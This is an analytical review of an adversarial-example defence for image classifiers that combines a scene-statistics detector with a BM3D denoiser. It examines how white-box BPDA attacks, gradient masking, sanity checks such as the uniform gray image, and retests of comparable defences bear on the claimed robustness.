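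CW was the most damaging attack in the gray-box tests on the colour datasets. On CIFAR-10, it cut the pipeline's accuracy to 83.7% at κ = 20 and 75.8% at κ = 50. If the attack ran without a limit on perturbation size, as CW normally does, a higher κ would have produced a larger perturbation, and BM3D would have needed a higher threshold to remove it.

### What the white-box attack did

For the white-box test, Kherchouche and colleagues combined PGD with BPDA, with the identity function, g(x) = x, standing in for the denoiser. As in the D3 tests, such an attack normally runs the real denoiser at every step and applies the gradient at its output to the attacked image. They don't say that they ran BM3D this way, but their results imply that the attack used its output in some way. An attack that ignored BM3D would have been the same as the gray-box attack, yet accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.8% in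 the gray-box test and 70.6% in the white-box one, with the same number of steps and apparently the same budget.

The attack as described is not designed to evade the detector. Its loss contains only the classifier's error, with no term for the SVM's score and nothing to keep the 18 features close to those of clean images. The test therefore does not meet Kherchouche and colleagues' own definition of a white-box attack, because the attacker accounted only for the denoiser. An attacker who evaded the detector would not have to deal with BM3D.

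The identity function also leaves out the network that predicts the denoising threshold. That network also takes the attacked image as input, so changing the image can change the filter's strength. Because it is an ordinary convolutional network, an attacker could compute its gradient and look for image changes that lower the threshold.

At 1,000 steps, the pipeline mislabelled 30.4% of the CIFAR-10 images. The classifier would have mislabelled some of these even without an attack. Each of the others could be an image that the detector missed or one that it flagged but BM3D failed to restore, and these two failures need different fixes. Kherchouche and colleagues report detection rates for FGSM, PGD and CW, but not for this attack.

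Accuracy fell only from 71.2% after 7 attack steps to 69.6% after 1,000. A drop this small can mean that the attack quickly found the worst images within the perturbation budget, or that its gradient stopped being useful after the first few steps.

A test with larger budgets on MNIST supports the second explanation, at least for that dataset. Kherchouche and colleagues report more than 86% accuracy at ε = 0.5 after 1,000 steps and present it as evidence of robustness under hard conditions. But with pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every pixel mid-grey. All the digits would then become the same image, and a classifier that gives them all one label would be right about 10% of the time. The attack could have done this to every image and evidently didn't, so the 86% is stronger evidence that the attack was weak than that the defence is robust.

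They also don't mention repeating the attack from several random starting points. Yang and colleagues did this with ME-Net on CIFAR-10, using 100-step attacks and counting an image as correct only if every attempt failed. Increasing the number of starting points from 10 to 50 noticeably lowered ME-Net's accuracy, from 48.7% to 44.8%, and lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 43.4% to 41.7%.

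### Where ME-Net does better

ME-Net scores higher than the pipeline in seven of the tests. Five of them use CW:

- In the gray-box tests on CIFAR-10, ME-Net leads by 84.0% to 83.7% at κ = 20 and by 77.1% to 75.8% at κ = 50.
- In the gray-box test on MNIST, it leads by 98.7% to 98.5% at κ = 50.
- In the black-box tests at κ = 50, it leads by 93.6% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and by 67.4% to 67.2% on Tiny-ImageNet.

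Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. If both teams used 10,000 test images, chance alone would produce a typical difference of about 0.6 points between two figures near 76%. The 1.3-point gap at κ = 50 is about twice that.

Even this gap depends on how Kherchouche and colleagues assembled the ME-Net row. They combined the best results of several versions, which made the comparison harder for their own method. In the gray-box comparison on CIFAR-10, the FGSM and PGD figures come from a version of ME-Net that keeps 80% to 100% of the pixels, while the CW figures come from one that keeps 40% to 60%. The first version scored 75.8% and 75.2% against the two CW attacks, so the pipeline would have led or tied in every column against that version alone. The second scored 79.2% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 84.0% for the first.

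The other two cases are the white-box tests with 7 steps of PGD, where ME-Net leads by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on Tiny-ImageNet. Kherchouche and colleagues attribute this mainly to ME-Net's randomness. Its mask changes from one run to the next, so each gradient is partly noise and a short attack makes slow progress. Results from longer attacks support this explanation. Between 7 and 20 steps, ME-Net's accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 74.1% to 61.6%, while the adversarially trained network, which has no random mask, dropped only from 50.0% to 47.1%. ME-Net's lead at 7 steps is therefore due more to the attack being too short than to a stronger defence.

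### The journal version and independent tests

Kherchouche and colleagues published the work in *Neural Computing and Applications* in December 2022. The abstract is almost identical to the 2021 version's and lists the same three datasets and threat models. It contains no accuracy figures, so it can't be used to confirm or update the figures above, which all date from 2021. No correction to them has been found.

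No independent reproduction of the full pipeline has turned up either. Aldahdooh and colleagues, who included two of the pipeline's developers, retested only a scene-statistics detector, and *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* did the same. Kherchouche and colleagues have released their source code, which may settle details that their paper does not specify, such as the constant C in the MSCN formula and the design of the substitute networks. Repeating the white-box test would require ten million runs of BM3D (1,000 steps on each of 10,000 images), which would take about two weeks for CIFAR-10 at the speed Dabov and colleagues measured on a laptop in 2007.

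## Whether the white-box results hold

Kherchouche and colleagues report that their pipeline still labels 69.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after 1,000 steps of white-box PGD. The pipeline's robust accuracy, meaning the share of test images for which no allowed change produces a wrong label, is at most 69.6%, because the attack may have missed changes that would produce one. It is probably much lower, because the attack ignored the detector, and because one of the paper's MNIST results is far higher than any classifier's robust accuracy could be.

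### Gradient masking and BPDA

PGD follows the gradient of the loss. If that gradient is zero, wrong or mostly noise, PGD fails even when a mislabelled image lies well within the budget. This is gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which the design of a defence can cause it:

- **Shattered gradients** come from steps that have no derivative, or from numerical instability.
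- **Stochastic gradients** come from random choices, which make each gradient a noisy estimate.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation, such as running a network many times in a row.

BM3D shatters gradients, so PGD can miss pixel changes that would alter the label. Suppose a simpler filter rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.25, so that 0.60 becomes 0.50. A slightly higher or lower value still gives 0.50, so the filter's slope is zero. The chain rule multiplies the classifier's slope by that zero, and PGD does not change the pixel. Yet raising the pixel to 0.63 would change the output to 0.75, which might be enough to change the label. BM3D's hard threshold has a similar effect, because it sets a coefficient below λ3D to zero but keeps its full value once it crosses the threshold. A small change in the image can also make the patch search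 swap one patch in a group for another, which changes the output abruptly.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, runs the real filter to get the output but uses a smooth stand-in for the filter when computing the gradient. For a denoiser g whose output resembles its input, the usual stand-in is the identity function, which has a slope of 1. With L for the classifier's loss, this gives

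∇ₓL(g(x)) ≈ ∇L, evaluated at the denoised image g(x).

In the rounding example, if the loss has a slope of 2 at 0.50, the chain rule gives a gradient of 0 × 2 = 0, while BPDA gives 1 × 2 = 2. PGD then raises the pixel until the rounded value jumps. Because BPDA's gradients are approximate, it often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The forward calculation also has to use the real filter. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in there too, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

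The identity is a poor approximation of a filter that changes the image a lot. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) ran 50 rounds of BPDA against six existing preprocessing defences, including JPEG compression and reducing the number of colours, and accuracy fell below 5% for five of them. The paper's own defences did better, which it attributes to random operations that move the filtered image far from the input.

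BM3D has no randomness, but the identity is still an inaccurate approximation of it, because the identity passes every change through while BM3D erases most changes that differ between similar patches. Part of the attack's perturbation budget therefore goes into changes that never reach the classifier. The mismatch should be worst on MNIST, where undoing a perturbation of 0.3 or more means changing many pixels by a third of their range.

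### What a white-box test has to show

Kherchouche and colleagues cite a guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019). It calls robustness a negative goal, because a defence is robust only if no attack can succeed, and nobody can try every attack. A good result is convincing only if the testers made a serious attempt to break their own defence. Several of the guide's recommendations apply directly to the pipeline:

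- Attack the whole defence from input to final label, with a loss that suits it.
- Check that doubling the number of steps finds no further adversarial images.
- Check that accuracy falls as the budget grows, and reaches the level of guessing when the budget is very large.
- Try attacks that use no gradients, which should do worse than those that do.
- Compare the defence with earlier ones at their accuracy under the strongest known attack.

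Carlini and colleagues warn that some useless defences would pass the full checklist, and that adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, didn't meet every item.

The 2021 test followed part of this advice. It used up to 1,000 steps and several budgets and included transferred attacks, and its source code is public. None of its attacks targeted the detector, and the transferred attacks were the only ones that didn't use gradients.

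### Two routes to a wrong label

An attacker can make the pipeline mislabel an image in two ways. Either the detector misses the altered image and the classifier mislabels it, or the detector flags the image and the classifier mislabels the denoised version. The pipeline is robust on a test image only if no allowed alteration succeeds in either way.

Let p be the share of test images that are safe on the unfiltered route, and q the share that are safe on the filtered route. Only images that are safe on both count as robust, so

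p + q − 1 ≤ robust accuracy ≤ the smaller of p and q.

If 70% of images are safe on the filtered route but only 20% on the unfiltered one, robust accuracy is at most 20% and could be zero, because an informed attacker can choose the weaker route for each image. A better denoiser would not raise that limit. The earlier calculation with detection and restoration rates instead gives the pipeline's average accuracy against one fixed attack.

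The 2021 attack did not target the detector, so it tested the unfiltered route only when the detector happened to miss an image.

The retest by Aldahdooh and colleagues suggests that p may already be below 69.6%. On CIFAR-10, the scene-statistics detector missed 42.9% of the images that fooled the classifier, even though they were made with ordinary PGD at 8/255, which isn't designed to evade the detector. If PGD fools the classifier on nearly every image, as it usually does without adversarial training, p is at most about 57%. This is only a rough estimate for the pipeline, because the retest used the 2020 detector, a different classifier and different training images. Kherchouche and colleagues, however, report that their own detector caught every successful PGD image.

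Even perfect detection of PGD would not make the unfiltered route safe. PGD tends to use most of its 8/255 budget, so the detector has been tested mainly on strong perturbations, which it detects most easily. The budget also allows any smaller perturbation, and an attacker who knows about the detector has a reason to choose a fainter one.

### The uniform gray image

Kherchouche and colleagues report more than 86% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.5. At that ε, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform gray image, which puts an exact limit on the pipeline's robust accuracy.

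The pipeline as described makes no random choices, so it always gives the gray image the same label, say "3". The gray image is then an allowed alteration of every other digit that the pipeline labels wrongly. The pipeline would do best by labeling the gray image as the most common digit, which in the MNIST test set is 1, with 1,135 of the 10,000 images. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 therefore cannot exceed 11.35%.

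This limit holds whether or not the detector flags the gray image, and whatever BM3D does to it. It holds even if the gray image crashes the program, which could happen because all its MSCN coefficients are zero, so the ratio r in the curve fitting becomes 0/0. Adding randomness wouldn't help on average either, because the gray image contains no information about the original digit.

For at least 74 of every 100 test images, an adversarial image existed but the attack failed to find it. Carlini and colleagues use the same example in their guide and say that no defence can beat random guessing at this budget.

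The argument doesn't rule out the results at smaller budgets. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so at ε = 0.45 a filter that rounded each pixel to black or white could still restore most digits. The 94.7% that Kherchouche and colleagues report at ε = 0.3 is therefore possible. But they used the same kind of attack at 0.3 as at 0.5, where it missed many adversarial images, so it may have missed others at 0.3. The CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet results also depend on this attack, and their budgets are too small for a similarly simple check.

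### Other signs of a weak attack

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking. Kherchouche and colleagues' results bear on three of them.

| Sign of gradient masking | The Kherchouche pipeline |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack does more damage than one with many steps | Not reported for attacks through the denoiser |
| A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one | No: on CIFAR-10, 20 steps of PGD leave 98.2% accuracy in the black-box test and 70.6% in the white-box test |
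| Accuracy stays high even with a huge budget | Yes, on MNIST at ε = 0.5 |
| Random sampling finds adversarial images where the gradient attack fails | Not reported |
| A larger budget hardly helps the attacker | Yes: the paper describes accuracy as robust to increases in ε |

Kherchouche and colleagues present the last result as a strength. A larger budget allows every image that a smaller one does, plus many more, so it should help the attacker considerably.

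*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) adds a further check. An attack that takes the defence into account should almost always do much more damage than one that ignores it. The pipeline's CIFAR-10 results pass this check, with a gap of about 24 points between the gray-box and white-box tests under 20 steps of PGD. On MNIST, the fall under 100 steps is only 4.4 points, from 99.3% to 94.9%. This small fall and the impossible result at ε = 0.5 suggest that BPDA with the identity worked especially badly on MNIST.

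The small drop between 7 and 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence, since it could also mean that the attack had converged. The adversarially trained network lost 3.2 points in the same comparison, and Athalye and colleagues believe that adversarial training doesn't mask gradients. But BPDA's inexact steps usually require a longer attack, so it is a little surprising that 7 steps lowered accuracy nearly as much as 1,000.

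A single-step attack through the denoiser would be an additional test that takes little compute. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a large gap between a reasonable single-step attack and stronger ones as a sign of gradient masking, because it implies that the gradient at the starting point doesn't point in a useful direction.

### Whether natural statistics are hard to fake

The unfiltered route is safe only if attackers cannot fool the classifier while keeping the statistics natural. Nothing in the detector's mathematics seems to prevent them from doing both. The MSCN coefficients are smooth functions of the pixels wherever the local deviation is above zero, and the fitted parameters and the SVM's score change almost smoothly with the coefficients. The detector therefore has a largely usable gradient, unlike BM3D.

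MNIST may be an exception. When the constant C is tiny, a faint speck on a blank background changes the coefficients so much that the gradient there can be extremely steep. This steepness could make a simple gradient attack fail without making the detector harder to fool by other means.

The small number of features also helps the attacker. Only 14 of the 18 can vary independently, so for very small changes to a CIFAR-10 image, holding all 18 constant removes at most 14 of the attacker's 3,072 degrees of freedom. If the detector uses only brightness, as BRISQUE does, colour changes that don't alter brightness have no effect on the features.

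This argument weakens as the perturbation grows. In the earlier example of a smooth sky, random changes of 8 grey levels raised the variance from 4 to 68, which no small correction could hide. An attacker would have to favour textured areas or make neighbouring pixels change together, and might then have too little freedom left to fool the classifier. Only an experiment can show how often an attacker can both fool the classifier and evade the detector within 8/255.

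The closest experiments are attacks on image-quality measures. In *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) altered images to mislead four measures, including BRISQUE, whose features the detector uses. They asked people to compare each altered image with its starting image, and counted a change as invisible if people failed to notice it 75% of the time. They found invisible changes that misled all four measures. When they altered an image only to raise its BRISQUE score, ignoring how visible the changes were, the image scored better but had annoying distortions.

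So an attacker can manipulate a score based on these features. However, the experiment used only 12 images, according to Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023) in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*. The experiment was also easier than an attack on the pipeline, because the altered images did not have to fool a classifier as well. Images that misled one measure did not mislead the others, so an attacker without a copy of the detector might find it harder to evade.

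Antsiferova and colleagues attacked 15 newer measures and found some of them highly resistant. They did not include BRISQUE, and the measures they tested rely on neural networks, so their results provide little evidence about scene statistics.

### The case for the pipeline

Kherchouche and colleagues went further than many teams that propose a defence by testing the denoiser with BPDA, the standard method for attacking filters that have no usable gradient. They cite Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues for the view that the identity function is often an effective substitute for the filter when computing gradients. The same basic method brought five of the six preprocessing defences in the 2020 comparison below 5%, while the pipeline kept 69.6%. This might mean BM3D is harder to get past than JPEG compression.

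It might also mean that the attack was poorly suited to BM3D. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking a new attack on a defence already known to be broken. Kherchouche and colleagues do not report such a check, which would at least have ruled out a fault in the code.

Another argument for the pipeline is that many attackers lack full knowledge of it. A company can keep the weights of its classifier, SVM and threshold predictor private. The black-box results, such as 98.2% on CIFAR-10, may then seem more relevant than the white-box ones.

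Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should not rely on keeping its method secret. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. They describe testing against an attacker unaware of the defence as a bare minimum. The Kherchouche pipeline's design and code are both public.

Secret weights may also offer less protection than they seem to. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet without access to the defender's networks. MagNet also combines a detector with a restoring stage. They trained their own copy of the defence, made adversarial images against the copy and transferred them to the original. The images needed only slightly more distortion than they did without the defence. The Kherchouche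 detector would be easy to copy, since it learned from just 2,000 images per dataset.

The gray-box and black-box results are still some evidence of how the defense performs against attackers who use standard tools without adapting them, but little evidence of how it performs against anyone who suspects that a filter is there.

### How similar defences fared in retests

Most defences with a comparable design have lost much of their reported accuracy under stronger attacks. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), and many of these failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them. They concluded that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial images are not. The Kherchouche detector relies on a similar assumption, that adversarial perturbations disturb natural scene statistics.

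A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. One of the broken filters deletes random pixels and restores them, like ME-Net, and another rebuilds the picture from patches of clean images, like D3. The best input filter they tested had kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet, and their attack reduced that accuracy to zero.

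They also examined local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a detector that compares an image with its neighbours and came second in the retest by Aldahdooh and colleagues. LID missed high-confidence adversarial images made by an attacker who was unaware of the detector.

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test, yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences they selected. The table combines both teams' results on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 or very close to it.

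| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which purifies images with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference, which blends the input with other images | 57% | 44% |
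| A set of adversarially trained detectors | 30% | 11% |

Adversarial training by itself held up. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the original claims for it and list its accuracy as 47%.

The last row is the most relevant to the unfiltered route. Yin and colleagues had designed an attack on both the classifier and the detectors, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to survive. But the original attack targeted detectors that it didn't need to fool. An attack with a better objective reduced accuracy by almost two-thirds, at a false positive rate of 5%.

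ME-Net is the pipeline's main rival in the white-box comparison. Its developers had used BPDA with the identity, as Kherchouche and colleagues later did. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced that attack, then averaged the gradient over 40 random masks at each step, which was enough to produce the lower figures in the table. ME-Net with adversarial training reached only 32%, while adversarial training alone gives over 40% for the same network. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that ME-Net was trained on attacks too weak to prepare it for stronger ones.

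Kherchouche and colleagues cite the paper that reports the retest in support of the identity function. They acknowledge that ME-Net would do worse against an attack that averages over its randomness, but they report the original 55.1% in their table. Carlini and colleagues advise using the lower, retested figure in such comparisons. Doing so would have widened the pipeline's lead, but the comparison would still be uneven because only ME-Net has faced a strong attack.

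ME-Net's particular weakness doesn't apply to the pipeline, which has no random mask to average out. Yang and colleagues ran two attacks that query the defence without using gradients, and ME-Net kept 81.8% and 90.9% accuracy, compared with 3.5% and 1.4% for an undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues give those results little weight because such attacks do badly against random defences. The pipeline has no such randomness, so a strong gradient-free attack, which hasn't been tried on it, would be more informative than it was for ME-Net. It could show whether the pipeline's robustness depends on a missing gradient.

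The two defences also use different classifiers. When Tramèr and colleagues removed ME-Net's filter and attacked the network alone, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, apparently because it had been trained on masked and reconstructed images. Kherchouche and colleagues mention no such training, and an ordinary network's accuracy typically drops to about zero under PGD. Almost all of their pipeline's robustness must therefore come from the detector and the denoiser.

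Weak testing has continued since then. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines Sabre, a preprocessing defence similar to ME-Net. Sabre's developers claimed robustness to adaptive attacks, but they had run only AutoAttack, a standard package not adapted to their defence. They knew that an earlier attack had broken ME-Net but did not try a similar one. According to the paper's full title, correcting one line of code breaks Sabre.

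No adaptive attack on both stages of the Kherchouche pipeline seems to have been published.

### Robust detection implies robust classification

Theory also gives a reason to doubt very high detection rates. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a limit on how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

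The theorem concerns a system that may reject an image instead of labelling it. The system counts as robust on a clean image if it labels that image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within distance ε. Given such a system, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at ε/2 on at least as large a share of images. The classifier works as follows:

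1. Run the original system. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within distance ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and use the label of that one.
3. If there is no such image, pick a label at random.

Suppose the original system is robust on a picture of a horse at ε = 8/255, and an attacker changes the picture by 4/255. If the system rejects the altered image, the classifier looks for an accepted image within 4/255 of it. At least one exists, because the original picture is that close and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original, so the system must label it "horse", and the classifier gives the right answer. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

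The search in the second step is far too slow to run on a real network, so the theorem doesn't produce a usable classifier, but it can be used to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. A claim of robust detection at ε implies a claim of robust classification at ε/2, and the state of the art in classification is much better established. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

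He estimated each claim by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the ordinary classification error from 100%. For the Kherchouche detector on CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 100% − 2.0% − 0% − 1.5% = 96.5%.

| Detector | Test | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 budget of 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
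| NIC | CIFAR-10, L∞ budget of 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 budget of 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| The Odds are Odd | CIFAR-10, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Kherchouche detector | CIFAR-10, L∞ budget of about 8/255 | 96.5% | 79% |

If the Kherchouche detector were as reliable against every attack as it was against FGSM, PGD and CW, it would imply a classifier with 96.5% accuracy at 4/255, more than 17 points above the best classifier of 2021. Kherchouche and colleagues do not claim this, and it is more likely that other attacks evade the detector.

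One of the 12 suspicious claims, a report of strong detection on MNIST at an L2 budget of 8.9, resembles the MNIST result at ε = 0.5. The L2 budget is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could usually replace a 3 with a real 8.

The theorem doesn't prove any detector's claim false, because extra computing power might conceivably make robust classification easier. Tramèr doubts this, since a lack of training data seems to limit today's robust classifiers more than a lack of computation. The proof also needs a true distance between images, so it doesn't cover attacks that place a visible patch on a picture. A detector can pass the check and still fail in practice. The Odds are Odd implied less robustness than the best classifiers had achieved, yet it was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

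For defences with mathematically proven guarantees, the results for classification and detection match closely. One classifier has a proven accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately developed detector has a proven accuracy of 37% at 8/255.

### Compared with more recent results

The pipeline labels every image, so its 69.6% accuracy at about 8/255 can be compared directly with that of other classifiers, without the theorem. Tramèr's figures for the best CIFAR-10 network of 2021 trained without extra data are 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, which suggest roughly 66% at 8/255. The pipeline would have slightly exceeded that with an ordinary classifier, an SVM and a 2007 denoiser.

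Its figure would still have been high in 2025, just above DDAD's 67.5% and further above those of the adversarially trained network and DiffPure in the same comparison. These are not overall records, and the attacks differ. The other three defences each faced an attack with much better gradients than the attack on BM3D, which approximated the denoiser by the identity when computing gradients.
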